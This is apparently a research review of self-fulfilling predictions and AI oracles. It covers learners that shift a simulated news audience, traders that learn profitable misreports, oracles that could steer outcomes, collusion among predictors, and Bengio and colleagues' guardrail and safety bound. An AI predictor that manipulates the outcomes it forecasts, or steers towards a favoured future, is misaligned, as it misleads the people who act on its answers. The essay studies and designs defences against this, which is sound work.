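The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours learners that do this. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training in both tests, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

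Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site. A small network predicted which type of article each visitor would click, and its prediction determined which article the site put at the top. Seeing an article increased a visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than plain training and changed visitors' interests faster and further. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of visitor within a few hundred steps.

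Krueger and colleagues built these environments so that changing the inputs would be rewarded, and the audience would have shifted somewhat under any learner. The experiments therefore show that selection can reveal an incentive that plain training hides, but they do not measure how often this happens in real products. In the news simulation, population-based training shifted the audience more than plain training did only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent. Among less accurate learners it shifted the audience less, so a developer who ran such a test only on weak models could miss the problem.

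### Simulated traders

Decision markets offer a different test, because Othman and Sandholm had already worked out which false forecasts should be profitable. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) let simulated traders learn from their profits. The principal chooses between two urns and wants a "red" one, in which two thirds of the balls are red, compared with one third in the other type. Each trader sees the current forecasts, draws a ball from one of the urns, and revises the forecasts for both. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the trader's strategy, so the trader can in principle learn to profit from influencing the decision.

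The traders learned to report accurately when the principal chose the better-looking urn 90 per cent of the time and divided the scores by the probability of that choice. Groups of 3 to 15 traders who each saw one ball did about as well as a single trader who saw all the balls.

Under the max rule, honest reporting was no longer the most profitable strategy. Most traders who worked alone still learned to report much as they had under the random rule, but some learned to lower the forecast for the urn they had no new information about. Wang and Pfeiffer don't report how many traders were in each group.

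Traders underreported only after drawing a red ball. To see why, suppose the current forecasts are 0.5 for the first urn and 0.7 for the second, and a trader draws from the first.

- **A red ball** raises the first urn's chance to 2/3. An honest trader earns nothing, because the principal still takes the second urn, whose forecast the trader left alone. Cutting the second forecast to just below 2/3 makes the principal take the first urn, for an expected profit of about 0.057 under the log score. A cut that is too small to change the decision costs less than 0.003.
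- **A blue ball** lowers the first urn's chance to 1/3. The possible profit is the same, but the trader would have to cut the second forecast from 0.7 to below 1/3. Stopping at 0.5 would leave the decision unchanged and cost about 0.082.

Gradient methods follow the local slope, so they can cross the shallow dip after a red ball much more easily than the deep one after a blue ball. This may also explain why Hudson's network learned manipulation so readily. Hudson's principal chose at random, with probabilities that changed smoothly with the forecasts, so even a tiny misreport changed those probabilities. Under the max rule, a small misreport usually makes the forecast less accurate without changing the choice.

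With three traders under the max rule, the first learned to exaggerate both urns' chances of being red and took most of the profit. The other two corrected the exaggeration, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. The selection effect from conditional markets can explain the exaggeration. A forecast is scored only if the principal takes that urn, which happens mainly when later traders have found evidence in its favor. In an extreme case, each urn has an even chance of being red and a later trader will discover both types. The principal then gets a red urn whenever there is one, which is three times in four. The first trader's best report is therefore 0.75 for both urns, although each has a true chance of 0.5.

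In these simulations, traders sometimes learned to tell a profitable lie and sometimes did not. Their strategies were very simple, with 12 adjustable numbers per trader. A system that could reason about the decision rule would not have to cross the dip one small step at a time.

### What old data leave open

When a network is trained only on historical records, its predictions cannot affect the outcomes. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They argue that historical data cannot determine which kind training will produce.

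In the running example, the event happens 20 per cent of the time when nobody reads a forecast. A network trained on those records could have learned any of the following policies.

| Policy | Answer on the old records | Answer once people will read it | True probability then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody will read the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Allow for readers' reactions and report honestly | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
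| Give the answer with the best expected score | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

All three have exactly the same training loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise notes that training on the records neither rewards nor penalises a model for accounting for its own influence. The paper adds that a language model's training text contains many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts will change events, so the model may learn that kind of reasoning while learning to predict the text.

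Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honest reporting rather than score maximisation. Both policies require estimating the probabilities, but a score maximiser must also calculate which forecast to announce. That extra calculation never improves the score on the training data, so training may favour the simpler policy. The two policies differ if, for example, announcing 80 per cent would make the true probability 80 per cent and announcing 30 per cent would make it 30 per cent. A score maximiser would announce 80 per cent, because the expected quadratic loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21, while an honest reporter could announce either.

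This argument depends on how strongly training favours simple policies. It is also little help in predicting whether a network will forecast as if nobody were reading or take its readers into account, since both policies are honest in a sense.

Training on old data also leaves open whether the network treats each prediction separately. A network that tried to maximise its total accuracy over all future questions would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy ones, while one that tried to minimise its total error would have an incentive to stop people asking. Neither could affect which questions came next in training, so neither would behave differently there from a network that treated each prediction separately. A reader asked why developers shouldn't rely on separate treatment, which seemed the natural default. Hudson agreed that it was the more likely result but replied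 that nothing in the training encourages it and that nobody could yet guarantee or test for it.

Feeding a system's answers back to it as inputs makes the question more pressing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that early answers could then make later ones easier to predict.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to close these routes through the design of the predictor inside the proposed "Scientist AI". Developers would train this predictor on a fixed set of records to estimate how probable a statement is given all the evidence. The records distinguish established facts from claims, so "a newspaper said the bank is failing" doesn't count as "the bank is failing".

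Under consequence-invariant training, no signal may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This applies to choosing between saved versions of a network as well as to the loss function. It would rule out population-based training that judged learners by their results after release.

The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers. It treats a released prediction as an outside intervention and estimates what would happen if the system released the number *q*. In the running example, its estimate should be 0.2 + 0.4*q*. A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, then looks for a value of *q* that equals the predictor's estimate for that *q*, and finds *q* = 1/3. If several values match, the program selects one by explicit criteria, and if none does, it looks for the closest match.

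This changes the problem of old data. The predictor no longer chooses what to announce, so it no longer chooses among the three policies in the table. But it must still learn how people react to forecasts, and it can't learn that from records of events that no forecast affected. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions do influence outcomes. The accuracy of the forecast then depends heavily on how well the lessons from those cases apply to real readers. If the predictor estimated the strength of the reaction at 0.3 when it was actually 0.4, the program would release a forecast of about 0.286, and the event would have a probability of 0.314.

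They also express consequence-invariance as a mathematical symmetry. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for a step to the right becomes the true probability. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting mostly right steps below 5 and mostly left steps above it. Every forecast would be accurate. Swapping left and right turns this predictor into one that steers to −5. Since the two targets are equally likely beforehand, consequence-invariant training has to treat the two predictors alike.

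This symmetry gives no protection against steering to position 0, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. It also applies to the training process, not to each network the process produces. A process equally likely to produce a network that steers to 5 and one that steers to −5 would satisfy the symmetry, even if both networks were dangerous. The safety argument therefore needs a further step showing that training rarely produces a network that steers at all.

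### The bound on dangerous predictors

Before releasing an answer, the proposed system asks the predictor whether the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, this guardrail withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit. Such a predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm again and again. Their theorem states that at every stage of training,

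probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible networks into narrow bands by loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

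The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C times what it was before, and so at most C × R. The average over the bands is therefore also at most C × R. The substantive claim is that C and R are both small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

Their case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. If one network in 100 made any particular error and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the figure is so small almost entirely because it assumes independence. A network that had learned one false general rule, such as "advice in a friendly tone is harmless", might make all 10,000 errors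 because of that rule, and the share could then be much closer to one in 100. They concede in an appendix that the argument weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous networks, so it could favour them only by accident. This rules out deliberate selection for good results after release, but not directly learned search, since a network might come to pursue goals internally because doing so helped it to explain the records. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors about harm to get past the guardrail, so the argument again depends on the size of R.

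They propose that other researchers search for dangerous networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem also requires the guardrail to be good enough even when the predictor is perfectly honest, because many small risks can add up. If the system released 1,000 answers and each added 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a disaster, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about 2 per cent. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by poor data, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several such predictors.

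### When predictions enter the next data set

Each training run uses a fixed set of records, so no prediction can affect the data its predictor learned from. But Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations before the next run, and some of those observations will be effects of earlier predictions.

Suppose the first predictor in the running example is trained on records from a time when nobody read forecasts, and the developers release its estimate of 0.2. The event then happens 28 per cent of the time. A second predictor trained only on the new records estimates 0.28, which raises the probability to 0.312, and a third estimates 0.312. No training run gives the predictor an incentive to manipulate, yet the successive estimates follow Morgenstern's chain of revisions towards 1/3. Bengio and colleagues would keep the old records in the training data, which slows the process.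 With equal numbers of old and new records, the second estimate would be 0.24.

In this example the drift makes the forecasts more accurate. In the bank run it could raise them from 65 per cent to the panic forecast of 90 per cent without any predictor aiming for it.

Good records can prevent the drift. If the second data set shows that the event happened 20 per cent of the time with no forecast and 28 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.2, the predictor can work out that the strength of the reaction is 0.4. The separate program can then forecast 1/3 straight away. This works only if the records show which forecasts people saw and nothing else changed at the same time. The records may not include a rival's forecast or one that people heard about second-hand.

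Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case that shows how acting on a prediction can make it wrong. A model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model's forecasts to give them less care would have removed the reason for their low risk.

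*Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that training data can reflect something close to a model's own influence if a very similar earlier model shaped the data. This doesn't by itself reward manipulation, because the new model still has to match outcomes that are already fixed. If the earlier model had made the world easier to predict, it would not have been rewarded for that during its own training.

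It could gain from selection between training runs. If developers continue with whichever design had the lowest loss after release, they repeat the comparison between the two cities and favour the network that reported 0.25. Bengio and colleagues' rule forbids selecting a predictor this way, and a company could apply it to designs by testing them all on the same fixed records. The rule would not bind the company's customers, though. If they buy from whichever firm's forecasts have most often come true, they may reward the firm whose forecasts did most to make events predictable.

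## Choosing among several self-fulfilling answers, 2026

A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still face a question with more than one correct answer. In Heitzig's start-up example, the founder has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, but a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once announced. All three forecasts would be honest, but choosing among them is a decision about her life, because she is nine times as likely to succeed if the oracle announces 0.9 instead of 0.1.

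Accuracy doesn't determine which answer to choose, because the expected quadratic loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, the same tie as in the bank run. Heitzig worries that an oracle could learn to use its rule for picking an answer to influence the future. If it came to favour a certain kind of future, it could steer towards it whenever a question had several correct answers, without making a false forecast.

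Two proposals from 2026 take the choice among self-fulfilling answers away from the predictor. One gives the choice to a separate program with written rules, and the other has the predictor report a set of probabilities.

### Criteria that an auditor can read

In the Scientist AI design, a program separate from the predictor chooses which number to release. Bengio and colleagues require this program to follow explicit, audited criteria. The criteria they accept include the predictor's calibration on its fixed training records, how close a candidate answer comes to making itself true, and the predictor's estimate of the harm that releasing the answer would cause.

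Only the harm estimate helps with the founder's question. Each of the three answers would come exactly true if released, and the predictor's calibration on old records is the same whichever number the program releases. Choosing the answer with the least predicted harm can break the tie. In the bank run, that would be the calm forecast of 10 per cent.

For the start-up, the forecast the program announces depends on what the developers count as harm. Suppose the founder keeps her day job after a forecast of 0.1 and mortgages her house after a forecast of 0.8 or 0.9. The program announces 0.9 if the harm is a failed business and 0.1 if it is losing the house.

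The guardrail, which compares releasing each answer with saying nothing, has the same dependence. With no forecast, the odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Announcing a 0.1 chance of success raises them to 9. A guardrail against business failure might therefore withhold the discouraging answer, but it would always release the encouraging one.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harm an important and very difficult normative question and don't try to resolve it. Their requirement lets an auditor read the criteria and object to them, but the criteria still reflect someone's preferences. The predictor also produces the harm estimates, so an error in them could switch the released forecast from 0.1 to 0.9.

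### Reporting a set

Heitzig looks for a rule that does not favor any outcome. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, and f(C) is the true probability of the event once people have read the report. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast. The empty set means the oracle gives no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability, which is 0.4 for the founder.

The construction has four steps.

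1. Take a candidate set C and list all its parts, meaning every set that can be made from its members. These include the empty set and C itself.
2. Work out the true probability that would follow from announcing each part, and collect the results in a new set, F(C).
3. Look for sets that reproduce themselves, so that F(C) = C.
4. Report the smallest of them.

A set that reproduces itself always contains the baseline, because the empty set is one of its subsets. It also contains the true probability that results from announcing the whole set, because every set is a subset of itself. If forecasts don't influence the event, every reaction is the same number, and the oracle reports only that number.

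The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It requires only that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), which holds here because a larger set keeps all the parts of the smaller one. To prove that the smallest set exists, call a set C "sealed" if F(C) lies inside C. At least one sealed set exists, since the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is sealed. Let M be the overlap of all the sealed sets.

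- M lies inside every sealed set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true for every sealed C, F(M) lies inside M, and M is itself sealed.
- Applying F again puts F(F(M)) inside F(M), so F(M) is sealed as well. M is the overlap of all the sealed sets and therefore lies inside F(M).

M and F(M) contain each other, so they are equal. Every set that reproduces itself is sealed and therefore contains M, so M is the smallest such set.

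This proof, unlike those of 1954, doesn't require the reaction to be continuous. In the epidemic example, no single forecast is correct. If nobody publishes a forecast, the probability of many infections is 1, so the set must contain 1. Announcing 1 triggers distancing, which prevents the infections, so the set must also contain 0. Any other announcement leads to one of the same two results. The smallest correct set is therefore {0, 1}, meaning that many infections are either certain or impossible, which is not much help to a government.

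### From the baseline to the fixed point

The smallest set can consist of separate points, so Heitzig also gives a version in which the oracle may report only an interval. F(C) is then the smallest interval that contains the baseline and the reactions to all the intervals inside C.

In the running example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p and the baseline is 0.2. The oracle can build its answer up from nothing:

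- With no answer, the probability is 0.2, so the first interval is the single point 0.2.
- Announcing 0.2 leads to 0.28, so the interval grows to 0.2–0.28.
- Announcing 0.28 leads to 0.312, so it grows to 0.2–0.312.
- The next upper ends are 0.3248 and 0.3299, and they approach 1/3.

The answer is the interval from 0.2 to 1/3. This interval reproduces itself because announcing a value inside it leads to a probability between 0.28 and 1/3, and giving no answer leads to a probability of 0.2.

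Heitzig proves that, under three conditions, the answer is the range from the baseline to the fixed point that a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and revising repeatedly. The reaction to single forecasts must be continuous, and it must never fall as the forecast rises. The reaction to an announced range must also stay within the span of reactions to the individual values in it. Investors who accept any precise forecast but panic at a vague one would violate this last condition.

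If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, a smallest interval still exists, but the fixed point can lie inside it. In Chan's election example, the favourite has an 80 per cent chance of winning with no forecast, and announcing 80 per cent cuts that to about 69. If people do not react unusually to a forecast given as a range, the smallest interval is 69 to 80 per cent, which contains the correct single forecast of 73.4 per cent.

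A practical oracle would round its intervals outwards, for example to two decimal places. In the running example, the steps then stop at 0.20–0.34. This rounding can only widen the answer, so the oracle never looks more certain than the exact method allows. Forecasts of several numbers are harder to round. For two numbers, Heitzig rounds to a polygon whose sides may face only certain directions. The proof that the result is within 0.01 of the exact answer uses about 1.4 million directions.

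The running example has only one correct forecast, 1/3, so there was no choice among self-fulfilling answers to remove, but the oracle still answers with a range. Once people have read that range, the true probability is between 0.28 and 1/3. The range extends below 0.28 only because of what would have happened without an answer. Heitzig objected that counterfactual oracles describe a world the reader was never in, and this range partly describes that world too.

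### What the smallest set leaves out

For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards the baseline. If a set has midpoint m and width w, and g(m) is the reaction to the single forecast m, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The smallest set contains everything from the pessimistic answer of 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It includes neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline of 0.40 is below 0.8, the threshold between the low and high answers, so repeated revisions starting there fall to 0.31 and then towards 0.10.

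Announcing this set would hurt the founder. Its midpoint is 0.25 and its width is 0.3, and g(0.25) is about 0.185, so her chance of success becomes

0.82 × 0.185 + 0.18 × 0.4 ≈ 0.22.

Although the rule favours no outcome for her and stops the oracle from choosing an answer for its effects, the resulting answer has still cut her chance from 40 per cent to 22 per cent.

Heitzig's wider variant uses the smallest self-reproducing set that contains the baseline and every correct single forecast. For the founder, this is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Announcing it leaves her with a 41 per cent chance, almost the same as with no answer, but she learns very little. Heitzig describes the choice between the two sets as a real modelling decision. Designers must also decide whether to allow any set or only intervals. They can make these decisions once, before anyone asks a question, so that the oracle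 doesn't have to choose between answers.

The smallest interval can also depend heavily on the baseline, the chance of a run with no forecast. Suppose ranges cause no unusual reactions in the bank run. The answer is then 10–59 per cent if the baseline is 59 per cent, but 61–90 per cent if it is 61 per cent. A two-point error in estimating the baseline could therefore replace a fairly reassuring forecast with an alarming one.

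Stopping at the nearest stable fixed point would not help. From 59 per cent, the nearest is 90 per cent, but the interval from 59 to 90 does not map to itself, because announcing 59 per cent leads to a probability of about 58.8 per cent, which is outside it.

Heitzig suggests the construction as a criterion for the program that Bengio and colleagues describe, although that program releases a single number. Sets could also help their guardrail. If the predicted risk of harm were a range, the system could release an answer when the whole range was acceptable, withhold it when no part of the range was, and refer other cases to someone else.

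### Learning and scoring sets

Finding the smallest set requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. With two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible intervals, counting single values, but each question produces an outcome only for the interval announced. If the three conditions hold, reactions to the 101 single values are enough, but the condition about ranges is a claim about how people react to vague answers, so it would need testing. Bengio and colleagues' program also needs estimates of reactions to the single values. Heitzig lists estimating people's reactions to answers as an open problem.

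Training an oracle to report sets directly would be difficult because ordinary scoring rules don't extend to them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a quadratic penalty that uses the upper end of a probability range if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. The penalty for the range from 0.2 to 1/3 is then 0.44 if the event happens and 0.04 otherwise. The penalty for the range from 0 to 1 is always zero, so it beats every narrower answer. They prove that no single-number score for such ranges can be strictly proper, and instead use several scores in order of priority.

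In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reach a similar result for sets in general. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every belief the expert considers possible. A problem arises when an expert can report either "0.2 to 1/3" or "0 to 1".

- For an expert who considers every probability possible, the wide report must do at least as well as the narrow one at every probability.
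- For an expert whose range is 0.2 to 1/3, the narrow report must do at least as well as the wide one throughout that range.

The two reports therefore have equal expected scores whenever the true probability is between 0.2 and 1/3. Each expected score is a linear function of the true probability, so the two must be equal everywhere. The expert gets the same score for either report and has no incentive to give the more informative one.

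Singh and colleagues restore the incentive with a random draw, much like the decision rules of 2011. The principal announces in advance the chance of using each way of weighing the probabilities in a set. After the expert reports, the principal draws one weighting, acts on it and pays the expert a share of the result. If every weighting has some chance of being drawn, honesty is strictly best for the expert. The principal's decisions must also respond to small differences between sets, since a commuter who can only ride or walk would treat many different sets alike. The method assumes that the report doesn't change the outcome, so it doesn't cover the founder's question.

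A principal could instead ask which single forecasts the expert would be willing to give under an ordinary strictly proper score. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that these forecasts depend on how the expert makes decisions. For example, an expert might think the true probability is either 0.1 or 0.9.

| How the expert decides | Forecasts the expert would give under the quadratic score |
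|---|---|
| Accepts any forecast that is best under at least one of the two beliefs | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Rejects a forecast only if some other one is better under both beliefs | Everything from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Picks the forecast with the best worst case | 0.5 |

Heitzig avoids the problem by training the network only to estimate the single probability that would follow each possible report. An ordinary proper score can train it on the outcomes of the reports people actually saw. A separate search then builds the set to report, and training must not adjust the network according to which set the search finds. This doesn't help a customer compare two oracles by their published ranges, because an oracle that always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong.

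## Who cited whom across the separate literatures

Heitzig begins with Morgenstern, Merton, Popper and the 1954 proofs, but cites nothing on decision markets and none of the recent papers by Oesterheld, Hudson or Boeken and their colleagues. Such gaps are common in this subject, which seven groups have written about: social scientists, decision-market theorists, machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, participants in the futarchy debate, philosophers and medical researchers.

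The table shows which of these groups four recent papers cite. "Social science" here means the 1954 proofs and the work of Morgenstern, Merton and Popper.

| Group cited | Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) | Hudson (2024) | Boeken and colleagues (2025) | Heitzig (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science, 1928–1957 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-market theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performative prediction in machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
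| Early proposals for AI oracles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Futarchy debate | No | No | No | No |
| Philosophy of self-influencing beliefs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medicine | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All four papers cite Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper on performative prediction. Two cite Hanson, but only for a 2003 paper on market design, so none cites his original proposal for decision markets.

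Othman and Sandholm (2010) and Chen and colleagues (2014) could not cite machine-learning work on performative prediction, which came later. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper on erasure, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took its scoring rules from Gneiting and Raftery. (Other reference lists call the paper *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and spell the second author's name O'Rorke.) Bengio and colleagues credit a similar idea, "counterfactual disconnection", to a 2017 paper on AI containment by Babcock and colleagues.

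Different vocabulary may have kept the groups apart. A forecast that is still correct after it is announced is a "correct public prediction" in the 1954 papers and "performatively stable" in Perdomo and colleagues' work. Heitzig calls it "self-consistent" and points out that all these terms describe the same condition. "Incentive compatible" also has two meanings. For Chen and colleagues, it describes a payment that makes honesty the expert's only best policy. For Boeken and colleagues, it describes a payment under which the expert's best reports are exactly those that lead to the best results for the person acting on them.

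### The people who made the connections

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked with Shi and Guo in 2009 on forecasters who can sabotage an outcome, and with Caspar Oesterheld in 2020 on paying for recommendations. Oesterheld wrote about futarchy in 2017. In 2023 he, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson published a paper on single forecasts that discusses decision markets, machine learning, AI oracles and philosophy together. Treutlein and Hudson did most of their work on it in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The four thank two people in the acknowledgements for pointing out relevant literature.

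Hudson then directly addressed Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result. Boeken and colleagues connected this work to the 1954 papers and to medicine. In machine learning, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, and later Perdomo, also returned to the 1954 proofs.

Knowing a neighbouring field helped Oesterheld and colleagues see which of its results they could use. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a limit on the distance between the stable prediction and the optimal one, and had shown how to shrink this distance by adding a penalty to the loss (regularisation). Oesterheld and colleagues proved a similar limit but rejected the penalty because it would make a scoring rule improper. Suppose a principal adds a penalty of (p − 0.5)² to the quadratic loss, where p is the reported probability. A weather forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 90 per cent would then do best by reporting 70 per cent,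 even though the forecast has no effect on the weather.

### Beliefs that change the facts

Philosophers have asked what a person should believe when the belief affects what is true. Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) presents several such cases and compares what evidential and causal theories recommend. Michael Caie and James Joyce also wrote on this question, but neither appears in the four reference lists. Oesterheld and colleagues note that some of Greaves's cases require beliefs about several things at once and involve people adopting beliefs they could know to be incorrect.

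Suppose a shop owner knows that her shop lost money last year. Her worry shows, so each of her ten employees has an even chance of leaving. If she could convince herself that the shop had made a profit, all ten would certainly stay. With accurate beliefs, her quadratic loss is 0 on the accounts and an expected 0.25 on each employee, or 2.5 in total. With the false belief, her loss is 1 on the accounts and 0 on the employees, so being wrong about last year's accounts makes her beliefs more accurate overall.

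In the scoring-rule papers, experts usually lie about an event that their forecast can influence or an action that nobody will take, but the shop owner gains from being wrong about a settled fact. An AI system scored on its total accuracy over several related questions could have the same incentive if people acted on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle also answers several questions and is scored on the total, but it has no such incentive because it earns a score only when all its answers are erased together before anyone reads them.

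### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In medicine, a prognosis can affect whether a patient gets treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) address this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Hudson cites an earlier paper on self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation.

Suppose a patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without intensive treatment and a 40 per cent chance with it, and doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk of death is below 60 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent would be correct because the doctors would withhold treatment, and a forecast of 40 per cent would also be correct because they would give it. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of its forecasts would find no fault with either, although the first leads to 50 more deaths per 100 patients. The first forecast even gets a better quadratic score, with an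 expected loss of 0.09 instead of 0.24.

Much of the work on scoring rules tries to make forecasts honest, but here an honest forecast can cause harm. Boeken and colleagues treat honesty and good outcomes as separate requirements and look for payments that meet both. In this example, the expert would forecast the risk both with and without treatment, and the doctors would choose the option with the lower risk. The hospital would pay the expert 1 if the patient survived, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Treatment raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, so a bonus that is always below 0.5 gives the expert no reason to steer the doctors away from it.

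Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons because new public health measures were expected to have little effect in that time.

### The same results found twice

Several groups discovered the same results, often with little wasted effort. Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to show that a continuous reaction has a fixed point, without citing Grunberg and Modigliani or Simon, who had used it for public predictions in 1954. This took them only one sentence. Their main question, which the 1954 papers didn't address, was whether an expert would have any incentive to report the fixed point.

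Participants in the futarchy debate repeated one another more directly. Hanson described decision selection bias in 2002, Anders_H gave a detailed example in 2015, and Oesterheld and Demski each made a related point in 2017.

Random draws also appeared several times as a way to keep forecasters honest, though they served different purposes. Chen, Kash and colleagues used one to choose actions in 2011, Armstrong and O'Rourke used one to erase answers in 2017, and Dynomight used one in 2022 to decide when bets would count. The 2011 scheme requires dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action. Teschner and colleagues left out that division in their 2017 experiment, so they did not test whether the scheme would keep real traders honest.

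Hudson's payment for competing predictors uses Kilgour and Gerchak's formula from 2004, but Hudson doesn't cite their paper. Hudson's theorem about choosing actions is new.

Research on collusion under this kind of payment would have been more useful to Hudson. With three or more predictors, averaging their forecasts can fail if each predictor acts alone, but Hudson proves that averaging works if groups of them can coordinate. In the earlier example, all three predictors report 0 for action A and correctly report 0.6 for B, although A's true chance of success is 0.8. Two of them could agree to report 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The averages would then be 0.53 and 0.47, the principal would choose A, and each of the two would expect to earn 0.32.

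Hudson's proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Chun and Shachter had already shown that when predictors disagree, a group can profit at an outsider's expense by hiding its disagreement. So the coordination that corrects the average in Hudson's model could hide information in a more realistic model. Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work but does not cite Chun and Shachter.

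### Known results that could have helped

Most of the citation gaps between the groups exist because they were asking different questions. Decision-market theorists wanted to help a principal choose well, and Oesterheld and colleagues observe that these theorists usually assume some knowledge of how forecasts affect outcomes. Researchers working on AI oracles mostly wanted to remove the influence of forecasts entirely. Even so, in several cases one group already had an answer that another could have used.

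Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. It learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned to predict what companies earned when nobody read its forecasts, but its published forecasts remained wrong. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a forecast, the network would forecast 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8.

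The method of the 1954 papers gives a correct public forecast of 10.5 for this company, which is the solution to p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. Armstrong and O'Rourke had a good reason not to reward the oracle for finding this number, since the reward would have depended on how people reacted to its answer. But a separate program could have solved the equation without giving the oracle that incentive. Bengio and colleagues proposed this separation nine years later.

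Boeken and colleagues overlooked work much closer to their own when they wrote that, to their knowledge, earlier research on scoring rules for performative forecasts covered only specific decision problems. Chan had studied scoring rules for a single published forecast in 2022, and Oesterheld and colleagues did so for general reaction functions in 2023. Boeken and colleagues do not cite Chan, and they use Oesterheld and colleagues' paper mainly for its treatment of fixed points.

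Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem for conditional forecasts is still a new result. Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 paper would have been most useful for events that happen only once, because Boeken and colleagues' payment for accuracy requires at least two observed outcomes. A principal who can observe only one outcome could use the 2023 paper's error bounds to choose an ordinary scoring rule and estimate how inaccurate the forecast might be.

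Boeken and colleagues assume that, for forecasts that guide a decision, no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In the futarchy debate, Hanson and his critics had spent years discussing when this assumption fails and how to address it, for example by holding the market just before the decision or by occasionally choosing at random. Their work could have helped a principal judge whether the assumption was reasonable.

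Heitzig could have used a result from decision markets. His method requires estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, and decision-market theorists had the same problem with actions nobody takes. Their solution would be to treat each possible answer as an action, give it some known chance of release, and divide the score by that chance. Every estimate could then be tested, and even a predictor that maximised its score would have an incentive to report them all honestly.

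This method would be hard to justify for a question like the bank run. Suppose the newspaper published a random whole-percentage forecast 1 per cent of the time. Each of the 101 possible forecasts would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing through the random draw, so some scores would be multiplied by about 10,000. The newspaper would also have to be willing to announce that a run was certain, whatever its AI predicted. The method would be easier to justify for forecasts of, say, product sales, where a misleading answer does less harm.
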